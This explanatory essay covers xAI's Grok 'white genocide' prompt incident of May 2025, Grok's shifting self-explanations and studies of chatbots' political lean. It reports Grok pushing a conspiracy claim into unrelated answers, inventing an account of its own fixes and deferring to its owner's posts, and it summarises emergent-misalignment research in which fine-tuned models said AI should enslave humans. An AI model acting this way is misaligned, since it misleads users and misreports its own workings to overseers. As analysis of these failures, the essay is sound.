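xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February 2025, and the new model soon embarrassed the company by telling users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI patched that. Users then found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the explanation that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin gave on X. An employee had thought the line would help and had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". This person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." Musk, according to Babuschkin,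 had nothing to do with it.

Babuschkin also thought the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt and had removed the line once they complained. He was partly right, since outsiders caught the change quickly and xAI could reverse it. But the company had lost control of changes to the prompt, and its own code reviewers had missed this one, according to eWeek.

The instruction didn't work very well. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a libertarian-leaning legal blog, quoted a report that Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The reasoning Grok displayed alongside that answer showed the instruction.

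The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after the line was removed. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although by xAI's account the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden adjustment. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin answered, "Good point". But a chatbot's answers vary from day to day. In May, AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) mentioned that Grok had recently named Musk as the likely biggest spreader of disinformation on X, so any tuning to protect him had not worked very well.

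### The claim about South Africa

"White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people. In its South African version, the victims are mainly white farmers. Believers usually cite farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". "Boer" refers to white Afrikaners, particularly farmers.

Murders on farms do happen, so the dispute is mostly about motive. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the motive in the vast majority of cases. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremism, which found that white people made up roughly 9 percent of South Africa's population but a smaller share of murder victims. A campaign of extermination would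 presumably have made their share of victims larger than their share of the population.

South African courts have treated the song as protected speech rather than incitement. That settles whether people may sing it but reveals little about why people attack farms. In a 2025 ruling that bears more directly on the claim, a High Court called the genocide "imagined". Grok cited both rulings that week, including the one on the song in the middle of an answer about baseball.

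The subject was already in the news. On May 12, Trump announced the arrival of the first Afrikaners his administration had accepted as refugees, a group of 59, and said they were escaping a genocide. His administration was cutting protections for refugees from most other countries at the time. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for the genocide of white people, AFP noted. He also complained that the "legacy media" ignored the subject because it didn't fit their narrative, according to Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa*.

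### From the crosses to xAI's statement

On Tuesday, May 13, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road that supposedly commemorated murdered white farmers. When another user asked Grok about it, Grok's reply largely debunked the claim, as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recounted in a New York Times column.

According to xAI, the prompt was changed at about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time. By Wednesday afternoon users had noticed something was wrong, and Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was posting screenshots. A baseball podcast's account had asked Grok for the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reported that Grok gave them and then turned to "the South African context". Grok ended the reply by noting "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses."

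Another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered correctly enough, then brought up white genocide in a new paragraph and added, "I remain skeptical of both narratives". It explained a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, then went on to "Kill the Boer". A Gizmodo writer tested Grok by asking "is this true?" about a comedian's photo of a golden retriever puppy. The reply, reproduced in Daily Kos' *Musk's AI bot can't stop babbling about the white genocide myth*, was about farm murders since 1994.

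Nobody outside the company knows how many such replies there were, and a full count is no longer possible because many were deleted. NBC News found more than 20, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short Circuits With White Genocide Rants*. The behavior can't have been rare, since CNBC reproduced it from several accounts, according to its report carried by NBC DFW. The replies stopped within a few hours, and by Thursday Grok's replies to Nolan and Smith described the genocide claim as "widely debunked."

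xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Its statement came late on Thursday, May 15. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp equivalent to 9:50 that evening in California, so the statement appeared less than 43 hours after the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed it in full. Someone had modified the prompt of "the Grok response bot" on X, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This violated xAI's policies and "core values", and whoever did it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly, but it named no one and didn't publish the text. In February Babuschkin had at least described the employee and denied that Musk was involved. The May statement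 did neither.

### The likely mechanism

Before xAI commented, two AI researchers suggested to 404 Media that the system prompt was the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta pointed out that Grok's replies were unrelated to users' questions. He thought a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only questions about South Africa and taken much longer to make. It looked to him as if someone was simply putting a block of text about white genocide in front of whatever users typed.

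Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but mentioned two other possibilities. One was a faulty fine-tuning run that left the model applying a newly learned pattern far too widely. The other was amplifying a concept inside the model, which Riedl said nobody does by accident. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, had demonstrated this technique in 2024. They found the part of Anthropic's model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, after which Claude brought the bridge into nearly everything, including advice on how to spend ten dollars.

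The timing suggests that a change to the system prompt caused the replies. The change took effect within hours and disappeared within hours, as one would expect of an edited text file. xAI then confirmed in a statement that the prompt had been changed. The company could have been lying about the mechanism too, but it is hard to see what it would have gained.

The text's contents are less certain. On Wednesday, Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the exact wording. *Make The Prompt Public*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of superhuman AI, reprints it. In this version, Grok was to accept the white genocide narrative "as real" and treat both the farm attacks and the song as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge that the issue was complex, but "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated." It was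 also to call for more primary data, stay skeptical of mainstream accounts that dismiss the claims, and not condone violence.

If the wording is genuine, it readily explains the off-topic replies. The instruction begins "When responding to queries", a condition that every message meets. An author who wanted to change what Grok said about South Africa could have written "when a user asks about farm attacks". The phrase "even if the query is unrelated" explicitly extends the rule to other questions, such as ones about puppies. The author may have intended that, but more likely had related questions in mind, such as ones about refugees, and didn't consider what else people ask a chatbot. If so, the mistake resembles the one in the medieval castle kitchen example, but on a more serious subject.

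The wording would also explain the noncommittal tone. Grok had to accept the claim and acknowledge its complexity, so it kept writing that the matter was "debated" or the truth "murky".

The part of the instruction about mainstream narratives is nearly as broad. On May 15, in a reply quoted by PolitiFact, Grok told a user that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust according to "mainstream sources", but that it was skeptical without "primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." The Decoder suggested that Grok had carried its instructions about South Africa over to another genocide. The wording fits that explanation well, but the off-topic replies had stopped by then, so either some of the instruction was still in place or something else was responsible. By May 21 Grok was using standard academic sources on both subjects.

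### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

Like Gemini's confession about the leprechaun, Grok's could be plausible without being based on knowledge of what had happened. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2025) warned against mistaking a chatbot's statements about itself for observations of itself, though he thought the statements could still be connected with how the system worked.

Grok's explanations varied with the day and the person asking. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have instructions to address white genocide, but by Thursday morning it was denying this. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* printed a different explanation from Grok, which was that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight because it was popular on X, and that xAI had fixed the problem by "rebalancing embeddings". This more technical-sounding account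 is almost certainly invented, since xAI blamed the prompt. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed a "rogue employee".

Some of these answers probably came from the news, since Grok can search X and the web while composing a reply. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* describes an exchange in which Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. An explanation in the newsletter The Present Age links to an article about Grok's earlier claim that its creators had instructed it. Users speculated about an instruction, Grok repeated the speculation, reporters wrote that Grok had confessed, and Grok could then cite their reports.

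A chatbot's quotation from its system prompt deserves somewhat more trust than its explanation of its own behavior. The model receives the prompt as text with every conversation and can copy it, whereas fine-tuning leaves no text to copy. In February, the line users found in Grok turned out to be real. In May, Grok also mentioned its instructions without being asked about them. In one off-topic reply, which Carrigan quotes from The Guardian, it described white genocide as something it was "instructed to accept as real based on the provided facts".

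But the text Tufekci received fits Grok's replies so well that Grok may have composed it from them. Anyone who had read a dozen replies could have written something similar, and Grok had access to far more. If xAI had already removed the instruction when she asked, Grok had nothing to copy. An instruction almost certainly existed, and it probably required Grok to take the claim seriously. The only evidence for the key phrase about unrelated queries is Grok's own output. xAI could settle the question by publishing the instruction.

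### What xAI promised

In its May 15 statement, xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could inspect every change. It would add checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

xAI did publish the prompts, which was more than most of its competitors had done. They were useful for about two months. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt containing the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who collects such episodes on his blog, found that this text had never appeared in the public repository. xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, which he judged clearly inadequate. A few days later the company did post its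 next corrections promptly, with an explanation. Some of Grok's other instructions became public by accident, when its website exposed the prompts for personas such as a "conspiracy theory" character, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported.

By the summer of 2026, xAI seemed to have stopped updating its published system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, dates the last update to December 2025. The index gave xAI an F overall, but xAI and Anthropic were the only two of its nine companies that had disclosed system prompts for their deployed models. Willison, however, wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

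The other two remedies are harder for outsiders to track. xAI already had a review process before May, but reviewers overlooked the February change and the May change bypassed them. It is impossible to say whether the new checks would have stopped either change without knowing who had access. xAI doesn't seem to have reported publicly on the monitoring team, and it didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey of company practices.

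### Jokes, suspicion and silence

Most commentators suspected Musk. He had motive and opportunity, and Grok had contradicted a post he shared only hours before the change. He said nothing about the incident while it was news, although he kept posting about South Africa. Gary Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, wasn't sure how seriously to take Grok's confession, but he had been predicting since February that Musk would use the chatbot to influence people's thinking. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee, it replied that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern." The reply is worthless as evidence, but it is a fair point, since Musk could presumably have authorized the change. A company can also call a change unauthorized after its owner has made it, and an employee might have been trying to please Musk or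 to embarrass him. Nothing that has come out since shows which of these explanations is right.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was in a long feud with Musk, wrote on X that he was sure xAI would soon provide "a full and transparent explanation". He then imitated Grok, adding that the matter could "only be properly understood in the context of white genocide in South Africa."

Altman was responding to Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, who thought the replies looked "like the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". Graham saw the bug as a sign of editorial interference. He added that he hoped it wasn't a patch, because it would be very bad if the people in charge of widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". UnHerd nevertheless used his remark about a patch to defend xAI. It described a theory circulating online that a developer had noticed many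 questions about white genocide and told Grok to treat the subject as controversial without dismissing it, after which something broke and Grok applied the rule everywhere.

UnHerd's theory has no named source, and xAI's admission that someone evaded review fits it poorly. But it does explain the evenhanded tone of the replies, and it resembles the wording that Tufekci obtained, except that her version also ordered Grok to accept the claim as real. Even under this theory, an instruction never to dismiss a false claim is a political choice, however sloppily the software carries it out. UnHerd concluded more generally that language models are liable to break and that each layer of human correction adds new ways for them to do so, and it gave Gemini's pictures as another example.

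The left now made the complaint about Grok that the right had made about Gemini. The Present Age's *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident Shows How AI Can Become a Propaganda Machine* argued that tech billionaires were presenting their systems as neutral while "programming their own biases" into them, which is almost exactly what Marc Andreessen had accused Google's staff of doing.

Republican politicians seem to have said very little about Grok's replies, though in 2024 House Republicans had mocked Gemini's pictures and Senator Lummis had written to Google about ideology in its models. Protesting would have been awkward, since the president had used the word "genocide" himself two days before the replies, and Musk was still advising him. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, The Spectator's *Grok's fascist screed was no one-off* attacked it harshly, but praise of Hitler is easier for a conservative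 magazine to condemn than a claim that the White House was repeating.

### An owner's power over a medium

Several writers thought that technical language missed the point, which was that Grok is a medium, like a newspaper, and someone who controlled it could change what it told the public overnight. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, by Casey Newton, quotes the journalist Max Read, who saw an unintended benefit in Musk's efforts to manipulate Grok because they invited "a political, rather than a mystical, understanding of artificial intelligence." People may defer to a machine that seems like an oracle, but once they know its owner can adjust it, they can be as suspicious of it as they already are of a cable channel.

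Newton concluded more broadly that whatever values models pick up in training, "ultimately they express what their creators tell them to." In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, found it ironic that Grok displayed exactly what Musk had accused Google of, "a clear political bias and editorial stance". She didn't think anyone could remove values from such a system, so she asked companies to publish prompts with a history of changes, give notice when they adjust a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, and provide records that let outsiders audit the output. She wondered whether xAI's new openness would be "transparency theater", and the later history of the repository partly justifies her doubt.

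In *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, the computer scientists Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) observed that developers wrote long system prompts to keep chatbots from producing hate speech and propaganda, and that someone at xAI had used the same tool to produce such content. The methods for keeping a model from making harmful statements can be used for bad purposes as well as good ones.

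Even the AI Futures Project, whose main worry is that superhuman AI could escape human control, treated the incident as a problem of power. Its members imagined a later Grok that steered users toward pro-Musk opinions too subtly for anyone to notice, and they feared that an owner could one day give secret orders to a far more capable system. They wanted companies to publish their prompts and the documents setting out a model's intended values, and they wanted legal protection for employees who reveal that the real ones differ from the published ones.

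The facts support much of this argument. Someone secretly altered a public source of information without giving its users a say, and for the second time in three months the change suited Musk. The argument doesn't depend on his having ordered it. If an employee acted alone, anyone with the right password could have changed Grok. That is still worrying, but it calls for tighter access controls rather than public suspicion of an owner.

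But Newton's sentence about creators is too strong. By Newton's own account, Grok had often disagreed with Musk, its owner, on immigration and transgender issues. If Tufekci's text is accurate, Grok's replies on May 14 also did not express what someone had told it to express.

### An instruction that half worked

In her column, Tufekci worried that owners could shape what people read, and that the tool's own makers do not fully understand or control it. The replies are the best evidence for the second concern. Someone had changed Grok's prompt, and if the text Tufekci got from Grok is accurate, the instruction was to treat white genocide as real. Grok kept raising the subject but then gave the case against the claim. In the baseball answer, it wrote that official data showed farm murders to be part of broader crime. In the HBO answer, it attributed to "courts and experts" the view that the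 attacks were general crime rather than racial targeting.

Riedl told 404 Media that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions. This may explain Grok's replies. Grok was supposed to be truth-seeking and evidence-based, and its training data must have included much text describing white genocide as a conspiracy theory. The one new paragraph of instructions conflicted with both. Guzdial similarly said that quickly making a language model express one person's ideology is harder than people assume.

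The instruction still had an effect. On Tuesday Grok largely debunked the claim, on Wednesday it called the claim debated, and on Thursday it was back to "widely debunked". For a day, Grok presented a discredited theory as an open question in threads where users hadn't asked about it. This might have worked as propaganda if the replies about puppies had not made the effort look ridiculous.

How far xAI lost control of Grok depends on what "control" means. xAI admitted that it had lost control of changes to Grok, but it could still stop the behavior and did so within a day. Control of the output is harder to judge, because the person who wrote the instruction and the company that disowned it wanted different things, and neither got them. If Tufekci's text is accurate, the off-topic replies followed a badly written instruction, and the failure was Grok's refusal to endorse the claim. If the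 real instruction mentioned only South Africa, the off-topic replies were also a failure of the model.

Owner power and weak control are therefore compatible explanations, and in May weak control limited what the owner's power could achieve. People noticed because the instruction was crude. Newton expected later interventions to be more subtle and more relevant to the question. According to the AI Futures Project, an owner with a few months could build the same slant into the model through fine-tuning, so that it appeared only when someone asked about South Africa and left no line in the prompt for users to find.

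## What tests show about chatbots' politics and developers' power to set them

Screenshots of strange answers cannot show whether a chatbot leans to one side in general, so researchers and reporters have put the same political questions to many models and counted the results. Most of them found a lean to the left. Counting answers can reveal such a pattern, but it cannot by itself show whether the developer intended it.

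### How the answers look to readers

Older tests mostly gave models political quizzes, which is not how people use chatbots. In 2025 three political scientists, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, had Americans judge more ordinary answers. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies. The judges compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) lists 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people.

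On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, so conservatives' dislike of the opinions does not fully explain the result. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. A year after the uproar over Gemini's pictures, they saw Google's models as the least slanted, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish those models from neutral. Surprisingly, readers in both parties ranked the models of xAI, Musk's supposedly anti-"woke" company, second furthest to the left.

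In one example, readers saw a slant in an answer about the death penalty because of what it left out. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", but the answer did not mention the families of victims or the possibility that executions deter murder.

Hall concedes that perception is an imperfect measure, because people can think a correct answer is slanted or a false one is neutral. Most of these questions are about values, so the problem is probably smaller than it would be in a study about vaccines.

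### The same questions a year later

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer models, limiting answers to 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by hand according to whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions and the results.

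| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. It gave one purely right-leaning answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing social media site Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

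With only about 30 questions, small differences mean little. Claude and Grok were probably one answer apart. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is large enough to matter.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. But the Post had asked each model every question five times, and the results stayed fairly stable. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, which is a reasonable complaint because a model limited to 30 words may drop one side of the argument. Gemini, however, fitted both sides into 30 words 93 percent of the time, so the limit doesn't make balance impossible, though it may show which side a model drops first.

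The Decoder raised a different concern, that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so balance would distort the facts. Such conflicts could explain some answers, but hardly those about the electoral college.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their own tests in late 2025, and their models looked much better in them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions of a question for each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the answers for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent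 lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. This does not necessarily conflict with the Post's 80 percent, because the two figures have different denominators. OpenAI counted all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a thousand were political and one in ten of those were slanted, the overall rate would be 0.01 percent.

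Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) examined the kind of complaint people had made about the Trump and Biden poems. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that posed the same task from opposite sides, such as arguing for a Democratic policy and for the corresponding Republican policy. A grading model checked whether both answers were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sides evenly in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic used its own model as the grader, though two competitors still scored higher than Claude.

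A model could pass Anthropic's test and fail the Post's. It might write equally good essays for both parties on request, but still give the left-wing argument when a user simply asks whether to abolish the death penalty.

### Grok in June and October

Four months after the Post's test, Grok's partisan leaning seemed to have reversed. On October 21, 2026, the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in that year's congressional and gubernatorial elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reported that Grok chose Republicans in 92 percent of races and GPT chose Democrats in 97 percent.

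The headline is slightly wrong about what the percentages count, though Grok's Republican lean and GPT's Democratic lean are still very large. The Taiwanese journalist Lin (林, 2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's published data and code. In the main sample, Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times each, for 1,437 answers per model. Grok refused 375 times. It named a Republican or a Democrat 1,038 times, and 952 of those answers named the Republican, which is 92 percent of its major-party choices and 66 percent of all its answers. GPT refused 313 times and named a Democrat 1,082 times, which is 97 percent of its major-party choices and 75 percent of all its answers.

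| | Washington Post, June 2026 | Convovo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.7 |
| Question | What to think about about 30 political issues | Whom to vote for in 479 races |
| Form of answer | Up to 30 words, with room for both sides | One named candidate |
| Result | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers | The Republican in 92% of answers that named a major-party candidate |

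The simplest explanation is that xAI changed Grok's politics between the two versions. Grok had not always favored Republicans. In November 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, complained that Grok had recommended Democrats in Virginia's elections because they would "prioritize progressive policies on education, affordability, and equity." That is a single answer, collected by a group looking for answers to criticize. To measure how much the version matters, someone would have to give both tests to both versions.

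Results also depend on the kind of question and the language it is asked in. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models from 27 families all gave center-left answers to abstract political questionnaires, but this lean did not carry over to concrete choices in referendums. Grok voted no on most of the referendums, regardless of their political direction. The French company Mistral's model approved 17 percent of proposals when Barmettler asked in German and 82 percent when he asked in Romansh, a language spoken by a small minority in Switzerland. This variation makes it less surprising that a model could argue for higher taxes in June and for Republicans in October.

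Forcing a choice also hides how strong a preference is. Suppose a model rates the Republican in every race at 51 points out of 100 and the Democrat at 49. If it must name one candidate and always names the higher-rated one, it picks Republicans 100 percent of the time, as would a model that rated them 90 to 10. Convovo told the models not to hedge or merely describe both sides, so the 92 percent measures how consistently Grok chose Republicans and is only weak evidence of how strongly it preferred them.

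Web search may matter most. Convovo's question gave only the name of the race, so the models had to look up who was running. In a follow-up, the team switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. This suggests that Grok's choices depended heavily on what it found online, but the follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show which one caused the refusals.

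IBTimes UK reported that Grok often cited conservative sources in Convovo's test. In almost the same weeks, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) ran the test described in *Inside AI's election news diet*. They asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, and Grok used The New York Times more than any other news outlet. Both findings can be true, because a request for a recommendation and a request for information lead to different searches, which turn up different newspapers.

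Both the Post and Convovo tested the models through an API, an interface that lets software send questions to a model directly instead of through the consumer app. Since both used an API, that can't explain why their results disagree, but it limits what either test shows about ordinary use. When Convovo put its question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to choose. Even the API did not give access to the model alone. Lin notes that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one) that Convovo had not written and could not read.

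Some people ask chatbots to pick their candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a Los Angeles psychotherapist who had used ChatGPT to choose among candidates for mayor and other offices and recommended the method on TikTok. To find out how ChatGPT answers such users, Princeton researchers had 160 people question it from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports outright endorsements in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

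The Princeton team also compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers shifted slightly toward the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. In one of the starker cases, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it on. The results are preliminary, and two language models rated the answers. But they suggest that a chatbot's political lean can vary with the user, which API tests don't detect.

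### Musk's corrections

Most developers deny wanting their chatbots to lean politically, so it is hard to tell whether they could make them do so. Musk is the exception. He has publicly complained about Grok's politics and promised to change them. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

xAI disowned the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt, but the change that followed in the summer was official. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and by July 8 xAI had given it a new system prompt with an instruction to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed a turn to the right. In one reply, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

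Musk also targeted individual answers, and one case suggests that a developer can get the answer it wants to a particular question overnight. When someone asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025), and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his longstanding concerns.

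In September 2025 The New York Times measured how far these changes had moved Grok overall. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, through the API under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a prompt if the record of old prompts is complete, but xAI's public record was not always complete that summer.

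According to FlowingData (2025), by July 11 the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, a shift Musk had presumably not asked for. Later changes to the prompt brought Grok closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

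The mixed result may have occurred because the instructions described an attitude without specifying the opinions the developer wanted. An order to distrust the media includes no position on abortion or the minimum wage. Grok's answers on 41 other topics would then have depended on which views its training data associated with people who distrust the media. A libertarian would fit that description, and imitating one would move Grok's answers right on taxes and left on abortion. This explanation is a guess.

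Grok also posted antisemitic messages that month, a much worse side effect that xAI blamed on its instruction about political correctness. The company withdrew the instruction and deleted posts.

Users then found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a political question, and that its answers tended to agree with him. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* describes suspicions of fine-tuning or hidden instructions. xAI said instead that Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or its owner thought. Simon Willison had guessed much the same after looking at Grok's reasoning and its prompt. xAI regarded the behavior as a fault and changed the prompt to stop it. If its explanation is right, Grok had adopted Musk's politics without anyone at the company telling it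 to.

### What else changes when a developer retrains a model

Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a system prompt does, and a small amount can shift the model's politics. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado trained models on politically slanted material and found it "relatively straightforward" to push them toward a chosen region of the political map with little data and modest computing power, Mind Matters reported. Anyone who wants a generally more conservative or progressive model can probably get one this way.

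Developers have a harder time changing only what they mean to change. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with politics. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When they asked the model a set of selected questions about other subjects, it gave what they called misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was merely bored. The original GPT-4o never did this. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent. They use the term *emergent misalignment* to mean that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside it.

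In a second version of the experiment, Betley's team kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples did not become hostile, so the first model seems to have learned from the deception as well as from the code. One way to put it is that the original fine-tuning made the model more likely to act like someone who would quietly sabotage a stranger's program, and to express that character's views on other subjects.

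Later work found the effect to be fairly general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. OpenAI researchers (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, located patterns inside GPT-4o that corresponded to such a character. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to largely restore the model's good behavior. Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their paper in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting rates of about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o.

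These experiments used harmful or deceptive material, and conservative opinions are neither, so the results don't show that training a model to favor lower taxes would lead it to endorse enslaving people. They support the more modest conclusion that changing one of a model's behaviors can change others. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style led to mentions of goblins outside that style, and xAI's instructions about the media changed Grok's answers on abortion.

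A developer can easily change one conspicuous answer or a model's general tone. Making a model more balanced is also fairly easy, at least in short answers. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall added an instruction to be neutral, readers saw less slant and considered the answers better. It is harder to give a model a specific set of opinions that holds up across subjects, languages and phrasings without changing anything else. Musk had been trying for about a year when the Post tested Grok 4.3, and the model still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.

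### Leans that nobody ordered

The Post's results are evidence against treating a left-leaning answer as proof of a left-leaning developer. The models that leaned left came from OpenAI, a Chinese company, a right-wing social network and Elon Musk's company. These developers are unlikely to share a political program, and two of them were openly trying for the opposite result. Similarities in how developers build these models are a better explanation. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers.

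Some of the lean seems to arise after pre-training. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models during the 2024 presidential campaign, and all of them preferred the Democratic nominee to the Republican. The preference was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in their base versions. Developers choose the guidelines and the raters, so a critic could reasonably see their influence in this result. But comparing base and tuned models can't show whether the slant was deliberate, because a company that rewards kind and inoffensive answers may get progressive-sounding ones without having thought about elections.

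In other cases the lean comes from outside the company. During Japan's general election of February 2026, researchers gave five models from three companies voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute, a research center at Stanford, the researchers concluded that the answers depended on which sources the models could reach online.

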